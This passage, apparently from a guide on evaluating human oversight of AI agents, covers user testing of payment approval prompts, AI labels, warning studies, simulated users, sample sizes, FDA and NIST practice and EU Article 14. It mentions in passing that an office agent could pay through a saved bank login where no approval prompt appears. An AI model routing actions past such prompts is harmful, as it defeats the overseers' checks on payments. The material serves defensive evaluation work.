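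There is some reason for doubt about small badges. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, summarise earlier laboratory studies of the security signs in web browsers. An eye-tracking study found that none of 16 people browsing normally looked at the lock icon or the other signs of a secure connection. In another study, 60 people received simulated phishing emails. The attack fooled 90% of those who saw a warning that didn't interrupt them, 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and none of those who saw Firefox's. These studies were small and concerned old browsers, and nearly everyone remembered the large AI label in the chatbot experiment described earlier. The auditor has no basis for saying that the badge works or that it fails:

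The mail tool adds an "AI" image to outgoing email. The image does not name the company, and recipients will not see it in plain-text messages or when their mail program blocks images. We have no evidence on whether recipients notice it or what they think it means.

The last finding is a line under the chat box: "The agent can make mistakes." The code proves that the line appears on every screen. It also shows that nothing else in the program depends on it, so deleting it would leave every payment and permission unchanged. Like any general disclaimer, it could help only by making people check more carefully. A link to further advice would probably add little, because Akhawe and Felt found that people clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. The auditor could write:

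The interface displays a general statement that the agent can make mistakes. We do not count this as a safeguard against wrong payments, because it does not restrict any action and we have no evidence that it changes what users check.

### Faults that a user study would miss

The saved bank login is the most useful finding in this audit, and a user study would probably have missed it. Participants who test an approval prompt see only the prompts that appear. The two kinds of evidence fit together like this:

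share of wrong payments stopped = share that trigger a prompt × share of those that the manager refuses.

Suppose 60% of wrong payments go through the payment tool and the manager refuses half of those. The safeguard stops 30% of all wrong payments, but a study of the prompt alone would show a 50% refusal rate. Code inspection can establish the 60%, which is also the most the prompt could stop. If the program never loaded the flag, that figure is zero, and testing the prompt on fifty managers would waste their time.

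Inspection also finds unnecessary confirmation prompts. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls. Its automatic verification repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for a retailer (13%). Some of the faulty rules required confirmation for tools that only read data, such as looking up a flight's status. Removing such a rule spares users a useless prompt before they learn to ignore it.

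Other faults are too rare or too slow to appear in a user study. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) checks whether an agent can repeat a costly action in a loop with no effective limit. *Agent Audit* (2026) scans an agent's code and configuration for problems such as exposed credentials before the agent is deployed. A participant could use the office agent for an hour without encountering either kind of problem.

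### Two browsers and 25 million warnings

Similar safeguards can have different effects, and the clearest evidence comes from web browsers. In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. Both browsers covered the whole page with the warning and let the user leave or continue. The table shows how often people continued.

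| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing attempt | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify a secure connection (SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

An auditor would have confirmed that both browsers had a warning that blocked the page and told the user about a danger. For malware and phishing, both browsers even relied on the same Google list of dangerous sites. The audit would not have suggested that Chrome users would click through SSL warnings twice as often.

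Akhawe and Felt considered five explanations for the 37-point gap in SSL warnings:

- **Clicks.** Continuing took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox. They doubted that this mattered much, because Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took more clicks than Firefox's and people still continued more often.
- **Appearance.** Firefox showed a policeman and the word "untrusted". This probably contributed, but they didn't think it was the main cause.
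- **Sites with no choice.** Chrome didn't let users continue at all on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures left out warnings that people might have been most likely to obey. This could explain up to 15 points.
- **Memory.** Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Someone who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times continues past one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome.
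- **Users.** People who choose different browsers may tolerate different risks. They thought this accounted for only a few points.

An auditor could have found three of these differences in the code: the number of clicks, the blocked sites and the stored decisions. But the auditor couldn't have learned from the code how much each one mattered. Chrome's designers added the second click to the malware and phishing warnings because they expected it to be a strong deterrent.

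The study did not randomly assign people to browsers, included only people who had agreed to share usage data, and took its Firefox figure for SSL warnings from users of a pre-release version. It shows that warnings with the same function can have very different results, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference came from their design.

### Borrowing a proven design

A replica of Firefox's SSL warning worked better in Chrome than Chrome's own warning, but not nearly as well as the original did in Firefox. In August 2013, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned some Chrome users to the replica and others to Chrome's warning, as they report in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome’s SSL Warning*. People continued past Chrome's warning 67.9% of the time and past the replica 56.1% of the time, compared with 33% for the original in Firefox.

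The replica lacked Firefox's final confirmation window, which the researchers estimated would have removed another 8 points. Even counting those 8 points, design accounted for only 12 to 20 points of the original 37-point gap. The rest had to come from other factors, such as the users or how the browser behaved at other times.

This was an unusually favourable case for borrowing, because the copy was nearly exact and did the same job in the same kind of product. Moving a payment prompt from a banking app to an office agent changes much more, because the banking customer has just typed in the amount, while the office manager is looking at a payment that someone else proposed. A proven design is a good first version to test, and its record gives some reason to expect an improvement, but not to predict its size.

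### What experts can predict

An expert review is cheaper than a user study. In the usual method, heuristic evaluation, reviewers check an interface against a list of principles, such as keeping the system's status visible and preventing errors. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) reports that in one of the original studies, a single reviewer caught between 20% and 50% of an interface's usability problems, and five reviewers together caught 55% to 90%.

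Reviewers also differ in what they find. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* cites research in which agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across studies. This is a reason to hire several reviewers and not to treat one expert's clean report as proof that an interface has no problems.

User testing also has limits. dscout, a user research company, describes a comparison in which nine teams tested a website with users, eight reviewed it as experts, and the two approaches found most of the same issues. Rolf Molich, a co-inventor of heuristic evaluation, concluded from such comparisons that researchers should never claim to have tested a site exhaustively.

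AI reviewers can find additional usability problems. *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) used a model to look for usability flaws in websites' source code. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025), GPT-4o found 21.2% of the issues that human experts had found and also reported several false alarms. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) suggests combining human and AI reviewers, since neither found most of the problems alone.

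However, finding a confusing label is easier than predicting how many people will approve a wrong payment. Even specialists found such predictions hard in the Chrome experiments. Felt and colleagues expected pictures of watching faces to make people more cautious, but adding a policeman to Chrome's warning made no useful difference (68.9% continued with the picture, compared with 67.9% without it). They also expected an extra click to help, but 98% of people who made the first click also made the second.

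For the next redesign, described in *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues followed published advice on warnings as closely as they could. They used short, plain text, made the safe choice a bright button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". Promoting the safe choice worked very well. In a randomised trial in 2014, the share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 30.9% to 58.3%.

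The plain text had much less effect. In the old layout, it raised the share of warnings people obeyed by only 1.2 points, to 32.1%. In a separate survey, respondents chose between two explanations of what might happen if they ignored the warning. The new text raised the share who chose correctly from 37.7% with the old Chrome text to 49.2%, which is still no better than guessing at random.

People can therefore behave more cautiously without understanding the danger. The trial also couldn't show that they made better decisions, because the researchers didn't know which warnings came from real attacks and which came from badly configured websites. Some of the extra caution may have kept people away from harmless sites, which is underreliance, though on a system other than an AI agent.

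There was good evidence that the change lasted. People obeyed 62% of warnings after the release, up from 37% for the previous version, and still obeyed 61% several months later. But most users saw at most one SSL warning a month, so these figures are weak evidence of how people would respond to an agent that asks for approval 154 times in a session.

### What usage logs can show

The browser studies relied on usage logs, so a company might reasonably ask why its own logs wouldn't be enough. Logs have a great advantage over laboratory studies because they record people doing their own work and facing real consequences. Akhawe and Felt cite a laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

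But an accurate log can still produce a misleading figure. In the first count of Firefox's SSL warnings, people appeared to continue past only 4.3% of them. The count included warnings inside small frames embedded in other pages, where users might never have seen them. When Akhawe and Felt counted only warnings that filled the page, the figure rose to 33.0%. A company would make the same mistake if its agent's prompts sometimes opened in a background window and were logged as refusals when they expired. The manager would appear to have refused many payments whose prompts they never saw.

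Logs also can't show whether someone who continued past a warning made an informed decision. They may not have read it, or they may have known that the website belongs to their own company and has an expired certificate. Chrome users continued past 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate, so at least some of them were responding to the type of problem. About half of the people who continued decided within roughly a second and a half, while those who left typically took longer. Decision time is only a clue, though, because a manager who knows the suppliers well may need just two seconds to recognise a correct payment.

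Logs are most useful for comparing versions. If the company assigns two prompts at random, the log can show which one leads to more refusals and whether the difference fades over the months. To find out which refusals were correct, someone still has to check a sample of the payments against the invoices.

### Simulated users

The newest proposal is to have language models play the users. Agent developers already do this in tests because simulated customers cost little and are always available. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

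The simulated customers were easier to help than real people. They gave more information at the start, complained less and were far more polite. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49.0% of messages contained polite language, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small trial, the researchers told a simulator about these differences and asked it to behave more like a person, but its overall realism score fell.

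The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty.

The averages hid much of the simulation's error. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks with simulated success rates of 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. American participants came close to that, averaging 45.2%. But people succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customers had never succeeded, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with 60% simulated success. Picking tasks because five simulated runs had failed probably exaggerated the first gap, since a few more runs might have succeeded,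 but it doesn't explain the second. The simulation's average error was also 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English.

Those studies measured whether agents completed tasks. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested whether models rely on an AI's answers as people do, which is closer to human-AI configuration. In the original human study, 50 people saw the beginning of an answer and decided whether to use it or look the answer up themselves. They used at least 83% of answers that began confidently and at most 15% of those that began with doubt.

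The best simulator was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points, only slightly better than the 27.2-point error from assuming the overall human average in every situation. One small model never relied on an answer, while another used most answers, even when they opened by expressing doubt. A larger model ranked the situations in nearly the same order as people did but missed the actual rates by 30.9 points. Wang and Hu used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better. However, their results don't support replacing people with simulators when measuring reliance.

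A simulated user can also seem human without making the decisions a person would. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared records of real and simulated users working with coding agents. They mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of their judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulator wrote and behaved plausibly enough to fool a reader, but this result doesn't show that it would approve the same faulty code as a person.

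Existing quality checks can miss that problem. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten kinds of fault into a simulator, for example by telling it to approve broken work or to favour one agent. They applied four published methods for judging simulators. Three detected five or six of the faults, and the other detected none. Some overall scores were higher for simulators that accepted broken work. The researchers' own method detected all ten faults, but they had designed both the faults and the method.

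Simulations of what people see and click have similar problems. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT's choices with those of 3,431 people in 12 studies of where users would first click on a screen. GPT's clicks differed significantly from people's in 53% of the tasks, and neither detailed personas nor a newer reasoning model usefully improved the match. The researchers work for a company that sells user testing, so they have an interest in this result, but the comparison used real data from several organisations.

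Inattention is also hard to simulate. A model receives every word of an approval prompt as input, while a manager may click without looking. In Anthropic's trial, a model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and people blocked 14%. That model was acting as a reviewer rather than a simulated person, but a simulated manager that read prompts as thoroughly would make almost any prompt look effective.

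Simulated users are much more useful for testing the software. They can send the office agent thousands of differently worded requests and find one that leads the agent to pay through the bank's website, where no prompt appears. To compare agents, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend starting with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same.

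## How to test these measures with real users

The audit of the office agent did not establish whether managers notice the payment prompt, understand it, make better decisions because of it and keep doing so. The company can find out with a user evaluation, which measures what real people do with the system. Suppose it wants to compare the rewritten prompt, which shows any earlier payment for the same invoice, with the vague one it uses now.

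### From the claim to the debrief

The company should begin with a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, it could claim that the new prompt raises the share of wrong payments that managers refuse from about 14% to 25%, and raises the share of right payments they refuse by no more than 2 points. "The new prompt improves oversight" is too vague to test. Writing down both thresholds beforehand stops the company from picking whichever result looks best afterwards.

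The participants should be people who would use the prompt, here office managers who approve payments, including some who do so only once a month. Each works through a realistic afternoon with a copy of the payment software that can't move money. The agent proposes 40 payments while emails and phone calls interrupt the participant. Two of the 40 contain planted errors, such as a second payment for one invoice or an account number that doesn't match. The rest are correct, as most payments are at work.

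Some of the correct payments should look suspicious. If the only repeated payment is the duplicate, a participant who refuses every repeat will always catch it. The test should include a genuine second instalment of the same amount to the same supplier. Someone with unlimited time should try the tasks first, to confirm that the available documents are enough to tell the instalment from the duplicate. The order of the tasks should also vary between participants, so that the same error doesn't always come late in the session, when people are tired.

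Participants shouldn't know which behaviour the researchers are measuring, because people who expect mistakes check more carefully than they would on a normal working day. The invitation can truthfully say that the study is about how managers work with an office agent, without mentioning the seeded errors.

The researchers then assign participants at random to the new prompt or the current one, with the same payments in both groups. Results from the new prompt alone would be hard to interpret, since a high catch rate might only mean that the errors were easy to spot.

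In the debrief, the interviewer starts with open questions about particular payments, such as "What happened here?", without revealing which were wrong. One manager may have refused the duplicate only because the amount seemed high. Another may have noticed the repeat but taken it for an instalment. The log would show a success for the first and a failure for the second, although neither understood the problem. After these questions, the interviewer explains the seeded errors and why participants weren't told about them. NIST suggests letting participants withdraw, or revoke consent for the use of their data. This matters more than usual here because they agreed to take part without knowing about the errors.

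### A measure for each aim

The same method works for labels and authority displays, but each needs its own task and its own measure.

| Aim | Task | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise who sent a message | A bookkeeper handles ten emails, some from people and some from agents | Agent emails identified as such; human emails mistaken for an agent's; correct answers on whom to contact |
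| People know what the agent may do | "Could it pay this supplier €4,000 twice this week?" | Correct answers, for permitted and forbidden actions separately |
| People block harmful actions | Payments with seeded errors | Wrong payments refused, out of all wrong payments |
| People let harmless actions through | Correct payments, some of them odd-looking | Right payments refused, out of all right payments |
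| The measure costs little time | The whole afternoon's work | Total minutes, including corrections |
| People know when they may be wrong | Ratings of how sure they are | Confidence compared with accuracy |

The questions about authority need to cover permitted actions as well as forbidden ones. Otherwise, a user who believes the agent can do nothing would answer them all correctly.

Researchers should check whether people feel less sure when they are wrong, as well as whether their overall confidence matches their accuracy. Suppose a manager approves all 40 payments, feels 95% sure of each decision and is right about 38, which is also 95%. The manager's confidence matches their accuracy overall, but they felt just as sure about the two mistakes. It is best to ask about confidence after the last payment, because asking after each one would prompt people to look again.

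### Refusing everything scores 100%

A manager who refused every payment would catch all the errors without reading anything, but the suppliers would never be paid. The researchers therefore need to measure the underreliance rate as well as the catch rate.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each payment arouses some suspicion and that the manager refuses when the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong payments arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the ranges are, or how well the manager can tell wrong payments from correct ones. Response bias is where the manager sets the threshold, or how readily they refuse when in doubt.

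If H is the share of wrong payments refused and F the share of right payments refused, then

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(2%) is −2.05. A d′ of zero means that the person refuses right and wrong payments equally often, and so can't tell them apart. A positive c means that they lean towards approving. (At exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly.)

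Suppose the company tests three prompts:

| Prompt | Wrong payments refused | Right payments refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present one | 20% | 2% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bright red warning | 50% | 12% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Shows the earlier payment | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The red warning more than doubles the catch rate, but it does so by making managers refuse more payments overall, without helping them recognise wrong ones. In 1,000 payments with 10 errors, it would stop three more wrong payments than the present prompt and hold up 99 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 33 times as much harm as a needless refusal. The prompt that shows the earlier payment catches just as many errors without the extra needless refusals.

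Separating sensitivity from threshold also helps explain why tests tend to overstate catch rates. The best threshold depends on how common errors are. Suppose a manager has a d′ of 2 and regards a missed error as ten times as bad as a needless refusal. If 5% of payments are wrong, as in the test above, the manager should set a threshold that catches 75% of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, as they might be at work, the best threshold catches 44%, even though the manager is just as skilled and conscientious. Sensitivity should therefore carry over from the test to the office better than the catch rate does, though fatigue and habituation can lower it too.

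With only two seeded errors per person, d′ means little for any individual, and researchers have to estimate it for the group.

### 203 people in each group

The figure of 14% in the company's claim is roughly the share of dangerous commands that people blocked in Anthropic's trial. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there (the 5% level). If each person meets one seeded error, the number needed in each group to detect a rise from 14% to 25% is

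n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.195 × 0.805) + 0.84 × √(0.14 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.75)]² / (0.25 − 0.14)² ≈ 203.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.195 is the average of the two catch rates. The company would need about 406 participants in total. A rise to 40% would be much easier to detect, and 45 participants per group would be enough. With 15 per group, the company could expect about two catches with the old prompt and four with the new one, a difference that could easily be luck.

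Giving each person more seeded errors reduces the number of participants needed, but not proportionally, because someone who misses one error will probably miss the next. If each person meets m errors and the correlation between their results is r, each person provides as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1) × r) people who meet one error each. With four errors and a correlation of 0.3, each participant counts as about two people, so 97 participants per group would be enough. But four errors in 40 payments would make a tenth of the payments wrong, and anyone who catches one error will start looking for others.

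A small test with no errors is only weak evidence that the error rate is low. Suppose 15 managers each meet one duplicate and all 15 refuse it. If the true error rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)¹⁵. That chance falls to 5% when r is 18%, so the 95% upper bound is 18%, and the test can't rule out that nearly one manager in five would approve the duplicate. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 managers with no errors.

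### What medical device makers already do

The medical device industry has long experience of such tests, and its usual minimum is 15 participants. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends at least 15 from each distinct group of users. The current version has the same title and dates from August 2026. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the revision updated definitions and moved the advice on reports to another document, but left the central framework intact. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) likewise reports no fundamental change in what the FDA expects of these tests.

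The manufacturer first identifies critical tasks, the ones that could seriously harm someone if a user did them wrongly or not at all. The FDA puts severity before probability because manufacturers can rarely predict which mistakes people will make, let alone how often. For the office agent, critical tasks might include refusing a payment to a fraudster's account and stopping the agent mid-run.

Small rounds of testing on unfinished designs come next. Participants may think aloud, and the designers fix what confuses them. The final stage, human factors validation, tests the finished design under realistic conditions and covers every critical task, including rare ones where the risk is serious. Participants may no longer think aloud, because people don't narrate their work in ordinary use. They receive only the training real users would get, then wait an hour or even several days before the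 test, since people forget what they have learned. The manufacturer's own employees normally can't take part.

Observers record both errors and close calls, in which someone goes wrong but recovers before harm occurs. An interview follows, but it can't replace observation because people sometimes make several errors and still have no complaints. In a hypothetical example from the guidance, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. Two others avoid the mistake but say the same screen confused them. A count of errors would include only the first three, though all five cases point to the same flaw.

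The FDA prefers that manufacturers design a hazard out. If they can't, they should add a protective measure such as an interlock or an alert, and only then rely on instructions and training. By this ranking, a general disclaimer is in the weakest class of measures. If people make serious errors in validation, the manufacturer has to provide new test data showing that its changes work, not just promise better instructions or more training.

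The minimum of 15 draws on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people used the same software. Random groups of five found 86% of the known problems on average, but the worst group found only 55%. Groups of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. The FDA uses such tests to discover flaws and their causes, and states that they are not meant to measure how often errors occur.

The precedent also stops fitting agents here, because the user of an infusion pump has to operate it correctly, while the office manager has to notice when something else has gone wrong, perhaps once in a hundred payments. A test with fifteen managers can reveal that nobody understands the line about the earlier payment, but the company still needs the larger trial to find out how often managers approve duplicates.

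### From a meeting room to months of work

| Study | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small usability test | Where people get confused, and why | Says little about how often |
| Laboratory trial | Whether a design causes better decisions | Nothing is at stake, and it is soon over |
| Field experiment | Whether it does so in real work | Few errors occur, and nobody knows in advance which actions are wrong |
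| Study over weeks or months | Whether the benefit lasts | People drop out, and the software changes |

In a laboratory, participants lose nothing if an imaginary company overpays. Researchers can offer a bonus that shrinks with every missed error, but participants would then earn the most by refusing every payment. To prevent this, the bonus must also shrink for needless refusals and slow work, but participants can then tell exactly what the study measures. A simpler remedy is to recruit people who approve payments for a living and give them familiar documents, so that they are more likely to follow their normal habits.

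NIST warns that laboratory results may not carry over to real conditions, and notes that field tests with large groups can estimate how likely a risk is in practice. Such tests take a lot of work when errors are rare. An office that makes six payments a week, 1% of them wrong, produces about three wrong payments a year. Collecting the 406 errors in the calculation above would take 130 offices a full year, and someone would then have to check the payments to find them. Assigning whole offices to each prompt is better than assigning individual managers, because colleagues talk to each other, but it raises the number needed further.

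The company can shorten the wait by seeding errors into real work, as in the practice exercises described earlier. Because this brings the test much closer to people's jobs, the company should tell managers beforehand that test payments may appear in the next few months. The notice will make everyone a little more alert, but it affects both groups equally, so the comparison remains fair. Researchers should keep individual results from the employer, and NIST recommends informed consent and compensation. The researchers also need a rule, set in advance, for ending the trial and giving everyone the safer prompt if one turns out to be much safer halfway through.

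Because a new prompt attracts attention, managers may read it carefully in the first week but click through it by the third month, so researchers should measure at both points. They also have to keep counting managers who turn the prompt off. Suppose 40 of 100 managers disable it. If the remaining 60 refuse half of the wrong payments and the other 40 refuse none, the whole group refuses 30%. Counting only the managers who kept the prompt on would give 50%.

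Long studies still need observation. The FDA considers relying only on people's own reports of how they use a device at home inadequate, because such reports can be incomplete or inaccurate. Similarly, a manager might write "checked all payments" in a diary for a week when the log shows that nobody opened an invoice.

### People an average can hide

Suppose 100 people test the new prompt. Ten of them use a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, and it skips the line about the earlier payment. If those ten refuse no wrong payments and the other 90 refuse 40% of theirs, the overall rate is 36%. That looks like a good result, but it doesn't show that the prompt fails to help blind managers.

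The FDA treats people as a separate group when their characteristics or tasks are likely to affect how they use the product. Its examples include age, education, literacy, and sensory or physical impairments, and it considers children and adults distinct populations. With 15 people in each group, the company has a reasonable chance of finding problems like the missing line. Estimating the new prompt's effect within each group would take another few hundred people per group.

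Disabled participants should use their own devices and settings, because problems tend to appear there. Someone who magnifies the screen may see the "Pay" button but not the warning above it. A prompt that expires after 30 seconds may record a refusal from someone who was still reading. If a manufacturer decides not to accommodate people who would otherwise be likely to use its medical device, the FDA expects the label to explain which abilities users need.

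Researchers should record participants' experience with computers, with AI and with the task separately, because people of the same age can have very different experience. A retired accountant and a person who has never banked online may both be 75, but they will probably read a payment prompt very differently. Researchers also need to recruit some people offline, since an online panel will miss those who rarely use a computer. They should give people who are new to AI no more explanation than the product provides, because extra teaching would affect the results.

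Tests with children need different tasks, such as using an agent that buys items in a game or sends messages to classmates. A parent has to consent, but the child should also agree and be free to stop. Researchers can learn more by asking a child who would be reading a message, or what would happen if they said "buy it", than by asking "Is this an AI?", because a child can repeat the word "AI" without knowing what it means. Hiding the purpose of a study is harder to justify with children, so researchers should do it only where the test can't work otherwise, and explain the real purpose immediately afterwards.

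### NIST's suggested actions and Article 14

NIST's generative AI profile contains several suggested actions on human-AI configuration that amount to user evaluation. Organisations should:

- test with users whether the instructions for a system are adequate
- check that participants represent the people who will use it
- include difficult situations, such as crises
- keep tests of people's proficiency separate from tests of the model's capabilities
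- monitor whether risk controls work, for example through field tests and user feedback

A model that passes an accountancy exam may be a good bookkeeper, but the exam doesn't test whether the office manager can supervise it. NIST also advises against drawing conclusions about a system from narrow or anecdotal assessments, and suggests that people developing a model should not run these exercises on it.

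NIST doesn't specify a sample size or an acceptable rate of missed errors for these voluntary actions, so a company could follow all of them with only five participants. Organisations choose their own minimum thresholds for approving a release.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will be binding only for high-risk systems, which include AI that sorts job applicants but probably not an agent that pays invoices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

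Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because a manager can know about the bias and still approve the second €4,800. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers have the duty to enable this awareness, and they describe the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. A provider can explain the bias in the manual, but the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) decides how many cases an employee has to approve in an hour.

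Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't prescribe a test with users or set the share of errors they must catch. Providers still have a good reason to test with users, because a stop button and a paragraph about automation bias are weak evidence that anyone can oversee the system effectively. For remote biometric identification, the article requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If each person independently caught 14% of false matches, the two together would catch 26% (1 − 0.86²). They would catch fewer if each relied on the other.

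According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the obligations for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already fall under certain EU product laws, the date is 2 August 2028. A listed system on the market before December 2027 is covered only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

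### What agent developers publish

Anthropic, an agent developer, has published a user evaluation with 1,053 testers. OpenAI's figures on automated review in Codex mostly describe the software's behavior, such as how many actions the automated reviewer approved, so they don't show what users would have noticed.

Anthropic's results leave out safe commands, so they allow only a rough estimate of d′. If the testers refused safe commands 3% of the time, as Claude Code users do with permission requests in general, then blocking 13.6% of dangerous commands gives them a d′ of about 0.8. The automated reviewer's rates given earlier (89% and 0.4%) give a d′ of about 3.9. The figures come from different people and tasks, so the estimate is crude. Still, it suggests that, besides any reluctance to refuse, the testers had trouble telling dangerous commands from safe ones or weren't looking closely enough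 to do so.

NIST suggests that organisations regularly publish reports on how their systems perform and what they have improved. For a user evaluation, a helpful report would give both refusal rates with the underlying numbers, describe the participants and the seeded errors, and name the software version. A buyer could then judge whether the tested users and errors resemble their own. An accounting firm, for example, would learn little from a test in which programmers looked for destructive commands.

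### When to test again

A test result applies to the version that people used, and agents change often. Medical device makers face the same problem, though their products change more slowly. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions* (Lenz, 2026) describes the questions for modified devices in a companion guidance of May 2026. The manufacturer first asks whether the change affects the user interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling. If it does, the manufacturer asks whether the change creates a critical task or affects an existing one. If so, the manufacturer considers the interface's complexity, its performance in past use and whether the existing safeguards are adequate. The answers determine whether the manufacturer should submit new validation data.

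After a design change, a new test can be limited to the parts that the change affects. If the manufacturer made the change because users had problems, the FDA also recommends showing participants the old and new versions side by side and asking whether the new one could cause other difficulties.

Replacing an agent's model may change its user interface even if every screen stays the same, because the FDA's 2016 definition of the term includes a device's logic of operation. There is also a practical reason to read that definition broadly, since more errors can get past users even when the new model makes fewer. Suppose the old model makes 200 errors in 10,000 payments, of which 160 are duplicates and 40 are wrong account numbers. With the new prompt, managers refuse half of the duplicates but only a tenth of the wrong account numbers, so 116 errors get through (80 + 36). A better model makes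 a quarter fewer errors, but 30 of its 150 are duplicates and 120 are wrong account numbers. If managers refuse the same share of each type, 123 errors get through (15 + 108), and the company loses slightly more money than before.

| Change to the office agent | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New wording or layout of the payment prompt | The comparison on seeded errors, with the previous prompt as the baseline |
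| New model, same screens | A check of which errors it makes, then the comparison if the mix has changed |
| New tool, such as a browser | Code inspection, then the questions about what the agent may do |
| New users, such as staff without accounting experience | At least a small usability test with them |
| A new colour for the company logo | Nothing |

A model change could also end the exemption for a listed high-risk system that was on the EU market before December 2027. If the change counts as a substantial modification, the system's provider has to meet Article 14.

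Companies won't always know when an agent has changed, because a supplier may update the model without much notice. NIST suggests continually tracking the outcomes of human-AI configurations. For the office agent, someone could compare 50 of each month's payments with the invoices and record which errors the manager approved. If wrong account numbers start to appear and the last test contained only duplicates, the company needs a new test.
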